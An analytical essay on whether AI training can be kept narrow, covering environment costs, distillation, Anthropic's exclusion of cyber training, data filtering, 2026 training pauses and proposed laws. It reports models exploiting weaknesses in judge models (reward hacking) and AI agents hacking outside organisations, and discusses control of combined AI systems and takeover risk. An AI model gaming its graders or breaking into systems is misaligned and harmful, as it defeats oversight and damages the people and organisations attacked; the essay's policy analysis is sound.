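| 25,000 tasks at the highest usual price | $50m | $3m | $60m | $113m | 0.59% |

The last row is there because some developers use far more than 1,000 tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, and Xiaomi used about 90,000 for MiMo-V2-Flash's coding agent. But developers can collect coding tasks automatically instead of buying them one at a time. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes, sets up the software, runs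 the tests and keeps the 21,336 that work as training tasks.

The computing estimate of $2,400 per task may be much too high for a modest run. Mehta and colleagues trained on 1,700 tasks with 64 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. At $2,400 per task, the computing would have cost about $4.1 million, enough to rent all 64 chips for nearly two and a half years if each costs $3 an hour (another assumption). A run lasting a month would have cost about $80 per task. Leading developers probably spend more, because for most tasks this model made only eight attempts, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Mechanize also has a commercial reason to emphasise computing costs, because expensive computing makes a well-made task look like good value.

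A developer can also avoid some of the other costs by using existing environments and having models write training material. *CUBE* (2026), a proposal for a common standard for testing agents, lists more than 40 environments in NVIDIA's open collection and more than 30 in another called OpenEnv. For a finance dataset, NVIDIA started with 565 questions written by experts and had models expand them into 366,243 questions with worked answers. In the same project, it generated 279,116 practice conversations about customer service and similar work, covering 838 domains. Its previous, smaller model had used 15,588 conversations covering five domains.

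A company that buys an environment can reuse it for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that developers also save the records of earlier RL runs and use them in midtraining. They say OpenAI pools data from its different programmes in this way. A later "mathematics-only" model from such a company could therefore have been trained on thousands of transcripts of agents doing office work before its RL began. To keep that model narrow, the developer would have to filter out those transcripts.

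These sums leave out staff, failed runs and testing, and they make breadth look more affordable than it is for a small company. One domain at $7.4 million would take about 15 per cent of a start-up's total budget of $50 million. OpenAI could add 50 domains at that price for $370 million, just under 2 per cent of its projected computing budget. At present prices, cost might keep some small developers' training narrow, but it would hardly affect the companies whose models are likely to be the most capable.

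Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the hardest part of supplying training tasks was producing more of them without letting the quality fall. Supervisors have to check that contractors haven't asked a language model to write the tasks, and each grader needs many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat it. One researcher said that many environments were useless because they were buggy, quickly generated copies of websites. Adding a new domain may therefore take months even when the developer can easily pay for it.

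### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the model can try a task many times and get a quick, reliable score. That is realistic for an expense report but not for much scientific work. A single biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Kourabi and Patel, and many take days.

Suppose a developer wants a model to attempt 1,000 biology tasks 64 times each, and every attempt needs a $1,000 experiment. The experiments alone would cost $64 million. A large developer could afford that, but time would be a bigger problem. If each experiment takes a day and the laboratory can run 100 at once, all 64,000 would take 640 days. A coding model could make the same number of attempts on rented computers within a few weeks.

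Companies are trying to shorten the wait for experimental results. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to train an AI scientist, is building a physical laboratory and plans to test ideas in simulators before running real experiments. Medra, another start-up, plans to fill a laboratory with hundreds of robots. Developers can also reward individual steps of an experiment before the final result arrives, but someone then has to judge each step. Kourabi and Patel expect the investment to pay off quickly, but note that laboratory automation is a decades-old problem. Slow feedback is probably the longest-lasting practical barrier to a general scientific agent.

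The lack of an automatic grader is a weaker barrier to training on a new domain than it appears. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek writes rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain, for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek trains the model both to attempt these tasks and to judge attempts against the rubrics, which requires only a small amount of human grading.

NVIDIA took a different approach to office work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a specialist model that reads supporting files and produces a document or spreadsheet. NVIDIA bought or licensed such tasks from a supplier called AfterQuery, had a stronger model attempt them, and used the recorded attempts for imitation and further training. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the specialist scored 49.5. Learning from it raised the main model's score from 28.9 to 46.7.

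Using a model as a judge increases the risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA found that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the models that scored their chat responses. Judges that reasoned before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger judge and trained it on more data. A developer can therefore extend training into domains where grading is poor before it can be confident about what the model has learned there.

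Shortages of experts may not hold developers back for long either. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality were difficult. Companies such as Mercor, Handshake and Surge already hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks and grading rubrics.

Some office work is also expensive to simulate because real companies keep untidy records. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company with more than 2,500 business records of 14 types. The records include conflicting dates and missing entries, and some searches return only part of the results without warning. Building such a company takes more work than copying a web page, but a supplier can sell it to several laboratories.

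### What developers say they train on

Technical reports are better evidence of what goes into particular models than interviews are, though developers choose what to publish. The detailed reports come mainly from companies that release their models' weights. Several of the most detailed come from NVIDIA, which may not be typical.

NVIDIA has kept adding domains to its training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes one RL run covering mathematics, science, coding, search, chat, tool use and several other areas, and reports that performance rose steadily across a wide range of benchmarks. By April 2026, NVIDIA was using 21 environments and 37 datasets for Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron 3 Ultra added office work. The latest report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes training on images and video, and a new environment in which the model searches company filings to answer questions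 a financial analyst might ask.

As the number of environments grew, mixing them all in one run became less effective. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that each domain then contributes only a few examples to each update, which weakens learning in that domain and makes the domains harder to balance. The difficulty seems to grow with the number of domains, which bears on the earlier uncertainty about whether five-domain experiments are a good guide to training on fifty. NVIDIA responded by training more than ten specialists and distilling them into one model, rather than reducing the number of domains.

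DeepSeek made a similar choice for its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Instead of the mixed RL stage it had used before, it trained a specialist for each domain, first by imitation and then by RL, and distilled more than ten of these specialists into a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* says this mostly avoids the performance loss that mixed RL or weight averaging often causes, but its account of the method includes no direct comparison.

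Other developers report similar breadth. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes agent training in code, search and tool use, with more than 150 simulated domains for tool use alone. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai also trained specialist models and combined them. The analysts Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge has sold environments to both Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and that these purchases contributed a great deal to GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

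| Report | Domains in RL | Scale | How the developer combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Mathematics, code, science, chat, safety, puzzles, tool use and others | 21 environments, 37 datasets | One mixed run, followed by separate stages for software engineering and human preferences |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Similar, with office work and search | More than ten specialists | Mixed run, then two rounds of distillation |
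| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Similar, with finance, images and video | Six specialists for the Super model | Mixed run, then distillation in two stages |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Mathematics, code and other domains | More than ten specialists | Distillation in place of mixed RL |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Software repair, command lines, web development, tool use | About 90,000 real coding tasks | Specialists, then distillation |
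| *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* | Code, search, tool use | More than 150 simulated tool domains | The same RL method in each domain |

Companies use specialist models as an intermediate step in building general ones. Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning specialist, for example, began as a copy of a model that had already had 120 steps of broad RL. It then trained on a mixture of 90 per cent science, 5 per cent mathematics and 5 per cent competitive coding, and only this stage looks close to domain-bound training. NVIDIA then distilled it into the general model, along with specialists in agent work, conversation and vision.

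The results from Nemotron 3 Ultra suggest that distillation transfers agent skills better than difficult academic reasoning. According to the model's report, distillation closed 86 per cent of the gap between the main model and the relevant specialist on the professional assignments in GDPval, 88 per cent on software repairs and 90 per cent on a customer-service benchmark. It closed only 17 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On a benchmark of command-line work, the combined model scored 54.0, above the specialist's 50.0.

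This pattern is worrying for domain-bound training, because the skills that matter most for acting over many steps were among the easiest to combine. Distillation worked poorly, though, when a specialist had learned from examples very different from the main model's, so NVIDIA first trained the main model to imitate a small amount of the specialist's training material. Without that step, the GDPval score reached only 35.3. A third party that tried to combine two published specialists might have the same problem, but it could use the same fix if it had suitable examples.

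NVIDIA also trained one specialist model by imitation in mathematics, code and natural science, then gave it RL only in subjects such as the humanities and sociology. The company reports that the model improved significantly in every domain tested, including the scientific ones. The report does not separate the size of that gain from the effect of the earlier imitation, but the result is another reason to doubt that a developer can tell from the subject of the tasks which abilities will improve.

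### Specialists that general models overtook

In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took the systems three days.

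A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model solved five of six problems and scored 35 points, which earned a gold medal. It worked from the ordinary text of the problems within the contest's time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general reasoning model.

The general systems did better, but not necessarily because they were general. They were a year newer, and Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI's winning model was a version of one of its coding models and benefited from large amounts of mathematics and coding data. It is safer to conclude only that a developer no longer had to give up breadth to reach this level in mathematics. If a safety policy limits developers to building mathematical specialists, those specialists may not be the best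 systems at mathematics.

For a time, AI companies also replaced separate coding models with general ones. OpenAI released Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained on code, in 2021. In 2023 it withdrew access to the Codex models and directed developers to its general chat models. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models into one, DeepSeek-V2.5, in 2024. One model is simpler to maintain than two, and customers who write code also want explanations and documents.

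But coding specialists did not disappear. OpenAI later reused the Codex name for new coding models, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7 Code. Kourabi and Patel note that the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf can train competitive models of their own without a large laboratory's resources, using data about how their customers work. Code is a big enough market to support specialists, and customers can easily see whether the software works. It is also among the least reassuring specialties for safety, because coding agents learn so much about carrying a long job through to the end.

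Protein structure prediction is a better example of lasting specialisation. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in a public database, and general language models have not made such systems unnecessary. The data are unlike ordinary text, the answer has a precise form, and a model can produce it without understanding people or planning a week's work. A developer could improve such a system for years without moving towards a general agent.

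A general agent can still use a narrow system like AlphaFold as a tool. In Periodic Labs' design, as Kourabi and Patel describe it, a language model chooses what to test and calls on smaller specialised models for particular calculations, which they remain the best at. AlphaFold's continued success therefore shows that narrow systems can be very valuable, but it does little to reduce the demand for a general system that coordinates them.

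Many products sold as specialists also start from models with broad training. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialised medical model built from general models that other companies had already trained to follow instructions. The developers trained one specialist for each category of task and then distilled them into a single model, so the method NVIDIA uses for a general agent also works within one field.

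### What customers and developers pay for

Narrow products attract paying customers. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that take an open model, often from Alibaba's Qwen family, and use RL to train it for one company's work, such as creating and closing support tickets. Some charge about a fifth of what OpenAI would charge for the same service and are gaining customers. But these start-ups often lose money, so their prices may not last. Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI and other large developers to eventually take most of the revenue by building custom models for big companies.

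If they are right, narrow deployment could grow without giving developers a reason to keep their main models narrow, because each custom model would start from a general one.

The suppliers' revenue is an indirect measure of how much developers expect to earn from broader training. Kourabi and Patel estimate Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year and report that Scale AI, an older supplier, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Neither figure is audited. Both companies also sell ordinary human-labelled data, so only part of this money pays for agent environments. The spending also reflects developers' forecasts of what their customers will eventually buy, which may be wrong.

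Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI's business sales grew faster than its consumer sales in 2025, which is some evidence that the customers exist and helps to explain the interest in spreadsheets and customer records. They doubt that agents will soon replace consultants or software engineers, and expect them mostly to make such people more productive, while automating repetitive work such as call-centre jobs. A call-centre agent could be quite narrow, but a consultant's assistant has to move between research, spreadsheets, email and slides, so the market for such assistants rewards breadth even if the agent never works alone.

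Website owners can make general agents less valuable by blocking them. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain. Amazon has a commercial motive, because an agent that shops for someone does not look at the advertisements. Kourabi and Patel expect Google, Meta and Microsoft to restrict access as well, as far as competition law allows. These restrictions reduce what general agents can earn, but they don't prevent developers from training agents to shop, because developers can use copies of the blocked sites.

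## Cases in which developers left out or paused training

Customer demand and prices give developers reasons to train models in more domains, but Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some training for safety reasons in 2026. Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of models it sold to the public, and both companies paused certain kinds of training for weeks at a time. Researchers had already gone further in tests that removed dangerous text before pretraining. None of these efforts aimed to keep a model's reasoning narrow in general, but they show what happens to an ability when a developer chooses not to train it, and how long developers have been willing to hold back.

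### An attempt to weaken cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and attacking flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 16 April it released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means weakening them while leaving its other abilities alone, but did not explain how. Bathgate wrote in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities* that he could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own leading models.

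The table compares Opus 4.7 with the model it replaced and with Mythos Preview. SWE-bench Pro measures general software engineering. In CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce known flaws in real software. In the Firefox test, it tries to turn known crashes in an old version of the browser into a working attack, and it gets credit for partial progress.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
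|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 15.2% | 35.2% | 86.8% |

The coding scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Most of the cyber scores come from Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic ran the cyber tests with its safety filters off.

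On CyberGym, the attempt seems to have worked. Opus 4.7 is much better at programming than Opus 4.6 but no better at reproducing flaws. On the Firefox test, though, Opus 4.7 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 score comes from an earlier run, and *Firefox 147*, by hugobowne, summarises that run. Mythos Preview scored 84 per cent in the earlier run and 86.8 per cent in the later one, so differences between the runs probably explain a few points of the rise but not 20.

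Anthropic did not publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction in cyber ability, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the system card as showing cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. If he is right, Anthropic slowed the growth of that ability without reversing it.

### Leaving cyber training out of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says that the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms this for that model and attributes its cyber skill to general improvements. This is the closest any leading developer has publicly come to restricting training by domain.

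Cyber skill rose anyway. The next table compares the two Opus models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, again with the filters off. OSS-Fuzz asks a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software and develop exploits, which are working attacks that use the flaws. ExploitBench starts from known flaws and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit the model completes. CyScenarioBench tests operations with several dependent stages. The last column applies this formula to the published scores:

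share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average steps | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
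| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 found security flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but was clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Its general coding improved greatly over the same period. According to Anthropic, it more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, which consists mostly of difficult software tasks, and came within 0.5 per cent of the company's best public model on CursorBench, another coding benchmark. The obvious explanation is that finding a security flaw takes the same skills as finding any other bug, so a developer can't teach one without teaching much of the other.

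Opus 5 is still weaker than Mythos 5 at exploits, and this gap is the best evidence that leaving out the cyber training had an effect. Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 or ahead of it on many general tests, so if cyber skill depended only on general ability, the two should have been equally good at exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz also attributes part of the weakness to the missing training. But Mythos 5 is stronger in biology too, so it may simply be better at very hard technical work. Settling the question would require comparing Opus 5 with a second copy that was also trained on cyber tasks.

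The UK government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models than Anthropic did. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against computer networks and concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In one simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. In a network with basic defences, where no model has completed the whole attack, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had done.

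Those networks contained outdated software and reused passwords, so a model could probably do well by patiently combining known weaknesses, without developing difficult new exploits. If that explains the result, leaving out cyber training limited the model's skill at developing exploits but did little to limit its planning over many steps. Anthropic's CyScenarioBench results are evidence against this explanation, since Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5, but Anthropic used only nine challenges. The institute also warned that its networks were small and had no active defenders.

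Anthropic released Opus 5 about 15 weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, which it had judged too risky for general release. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, with some success on 79.4 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets compared with 76.7 per cent. It still produced fewer complete OSS-Fuzz exploits, four compared with 12. The safety margin relative to Mythos Preview therefore lasted less than four months for finding flaws, which is one part of the excluded domain.

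### Filters, customers and the stronger model

Anthropic's filters reduced what users could do with the models much more than leaving out training did. With the filters on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 78.8 per cent without them. Neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 scored any points on the Firefox test with filters on.

But filters restrict the model only as Anthropic deploys it. Anthropic removes some of them for approved security professionals, and they wouldn't help if someone stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere. In such cases, people are protected only by the limits of the model's abilities, and Opus 5 was very capable.

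Leaving the training out also made Opus 5 easier to sell, which gives a developer good reason to keep leaving it out. Because Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at exploits, Anthropic could give it looser filters than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic expects the looser filters to intervene about 85 per cent less often. Programmers who kept running into Fable 5's filters would probably find Opus 5 more convenient, and it costs half as much.

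This also shows how hard it is to define the boundary of an excluded domain. Anthropic lets all users search source code for flaws with Opus 5, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing software. Its filters block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. A rule for excluding a domain from training would need to make similar distinctions across thousands of tasks.

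Anthropic also had a stronger model for customers who needed one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), in June the company offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 used the same underlying model but passed certain high-risk requests to Opus 4.8. The decision to leave out cyber training thus applied to one product line. Anthropic could still sell advanced cyber skills to selected buyers, so it gave up much less revenue than it would have by leaving the domain altogether.

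### Removing dangerous text before pretraining

Opus 5 was not deliberately given cyber tasks to practise, but it had already learned from a huge amount of text that probably covered computer security. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text from the training data, focusing on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and a small AI model then decided which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection.

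Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. To test whether this effect would last, they trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to this attack, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps of similar training.

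The mathematical skill that a model lost in the earlier experiment came back much more easily, probably because most of it was still in the model. When a model has never read about a subject, an attacker has much less to recover and has to teach the subject from the beginning.

The resistance has limits. Even the largest attack added only about 0.05 per cent to the roughly 550 billion tokens the models had trained on. A company that had the removed documents could train on them for far longer. Filtering is therefore a better defence against someone who downloads a published model than against the developer, who can put the text back before the next pretraining run.

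A more serious weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. They lacked the filtered facts but could still read and reason. An agent with web access could look up much of what its developer had removed, unless the developer also restricted its searches.

Later work suggests that filtering could become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. Removing tokens did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. In the largest models tested, it worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000 would have. Those models had fewer than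 two billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at the size of commercial models.

These results support leaving out specialised knowledge more than they support leaving out planning. A classifier can recognise documents that contain facts about a particular virus, but people describe plans in novels, business emails, recipes and histories of wars. A developer that removed all of this would have little text left. Cybersecurity is somewhere in between, because some of its knowledge is specialised and much of it is knowledge of how software works.

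### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both among several such incidents that year. Both developers then stopped some of their training.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 18 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says the pause covered RL to prepare the company's latest models for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August.

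Anthropic described its pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company stopped using higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside testers. This pause resembles domain-bound training more than the others do, because Anthropic selected the training to stop by type of environment. But it based that selection on how risky the training was to run, and it did not promise to leave any skill out of its models.

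OpenAI's second pause began in September, about four weeks after the large run restarted. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after further incidents involving its agents. The company also stopped evaluating its most capable models or running them with tools, and said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. KTVU reported that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

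Both companies paused training in response to risk, and neither committed to keeping its models narrow. A pause can prevent harm while a company repairs its security, but once training resumes, the company can train the model on the same range of tasks as before.

### Delaying the next Claude model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In his post, which Common Dreams reproduced, he said the delay was to improve security and alignment. It moved the start from November to January, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

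Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from RL, pretraining and related teams to safety and security, and was increasing the number to well over 100. It had also put off the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It was trying out a separate rule to wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research on making AI more capable, though safety research was exempt.

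Six weeks could matter a lot in a close race. Amodei said leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay to everything it did would use up nearly half of that lead. The actual setback was probably smaller, because other research continued and customers kept getting new products. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

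The delay looks even shorter relative to the speed of AI development. The nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at this doubled speed, the company would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

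Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay cost little. The company was joining important stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so some funds had to buy its shares regardless of the news. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, so some investors already knew.

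Outsiders can hardly check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. The prospectus makes the claim more credible, because a false statement there could have legal consequences, but it does not show that the company would have been ready to start in November.

Anthropic has held back finished models for much longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences". Tech Trenches quotes him as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has a reason to emphasise these losses, and nobody can observe what Anthropic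 would have earned without the delays. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

Delaying a release gives others time to prepare, but it doesn't remove the ability from the model. Anthropic could still learn from Mythos and supply it to selected partners while the public waited.

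### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Before these pauses, Anthropic had weakened a pledge that might have required one. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

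The new condition follows the same logic as the earlier example with a rival, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and safety work is under the most pressure. Outsiders could not easily predict when Anthropic would consider its lead significant.

Anthropic had also changed an earlier commitment. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The replacement still lacked the detailed warning signs the original had promised.

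Within a year of dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic had suspended some RL and delayed a pretraining run, so a company can show restraint without having promised it. A promise gives some assurance to others, such as a competitor deciding whether to slow down too, but a policy that the company can rewrite gives them little. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement itself.

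### How long, how much and how easily undone

Anthropic kept cyber training out of at least two successive models, while the training pauses whose length was reported lasted only weeks. Much of the reason is probably that leaving out cyber training loses less revenue than pausing. Those Opus models were still excellent at coding, and Anthropic had Mythos for customers who needed more cyber skill. A pause delays improvements that every customer might pay for, so a developer has a reason to end it as soon as it thinks it can.

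All of these restrictions also excluded much less than a policy of training only on mathematics would. Anthropic left out one dangerous subject and went on training for code, office work and long tasks on a computer. Neither company gave up a large, ordinary market for safety while its rivals served it, so the cases don't show whether a developer would do that even for a year.

A developer could reverse any of these decisions. It can restart a paused run whenever it chooses, and adding cyber tasks to a future Opus model would require little more than environments and computing time. Data removed before pretraining are harder to restore to an existing model, so of these measures, filtering is the hardest for outsiders to undo. The developer can still include the data when it pretrains its next model.

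## Laws and proposals that would keep AI narrow, and how to check compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose voluntarily which training to leave out or pause, and either could reverse its decision. A law covering every developer would remove much of the commercial penalty for staying narrow, because no rival could legally sell a more general system. But lawmakers would have to define how broad training may be, and inspectors would need a way to find out what a developer had trained a model to do.

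### Three properties that are dangerous together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Autonomy here means acting independently, generality means breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective and would allow AI systems to replace them entirely.

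*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives examples of the systems that worry Aguirre least. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but does only one thing. A small language model covers many subjects but is neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is superhuman, but only at Go. Aguirre expects systems that combine two of these properties to be more useful and riskier, and says managing them would take major effort.

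Restricting training to certain domains limits only a model's generality. A coding agent that can work alone for hours already has a good deal of autonomy and intelligence, so training it in a few more domains could bring it close to what Aguirre wants to prohibit.

Under his plan, governments would require developers to measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI systems, and would then cap both amounts, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours from that liability. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before development, while specialised systems would get lighter oversight.

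Liability rewards narrowness most directly. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the developer stayed narrow once it had to bear more than 10 per cent of the harm from a general system. A safe harbour would make the narrow system even more attractive, but it would also give developers a strong financial reason to argue that their products fell just short of counting as general on one property.

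A compute cap limits how powerful a system can become but not how many subjects it covers. Aguirre expects companies under a cap to make their smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. They could also make small general systems, like the four-billion-parameter models in the mixed-training experiments.

Aguirre would also let developers combine limited systems into a general, highly capable whole, provided that people can monitor and control it. Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows how important that condition is. Aguirre wants any guarantee of control to include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes mathematical proofs can supply both, but acknowledges that such proofs now work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

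The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names a very similar trio of properties, describing AI agents as "increasingly autonomous, capable, and widely applicable". It attributes distinct risks to their ability to act. But its practical principles for agents include giving each one only the permissions it needs, keeping it easy to interrupt and having people oversee it. These principles limit how people use a general model, and a developer could follow all of them while training on every domain it could afford.

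### The Sanders–Casar bill

The clearest attempt to write a limit on breadth into law is a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their September 2026 summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The bill would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

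The modification clause matters a great deal for domain-bound training. Suppose a company sells a mathematics specialist built on a very strong base model. Without the clause, the specialist might fall outside the definition because it is poor at office work and tool use, even though a customer could later add those skills in a short training run. The clause would make the specialist itself illegal if the broadened version would match people across a broad range of tasks.

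However, the clause might cover nearly every specialist model of that kind, since most start from a general base model. If a court considered it easy to retrain them as general assistants, a developer with a powerful enough base model could not comply by keeping its reasoning training narrow. The clause would not cover AlphaFold, because a short training run could not turn a protein predictor into an office assistant.

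Lawmakers could make the clause workable by defining an easy modification, for example as one that needs no more than 1 per cent of the model's original training compute and 10,000 practice tasks. An independent laboratory could then train the model on the missing domains within those limits and measure how good it became.

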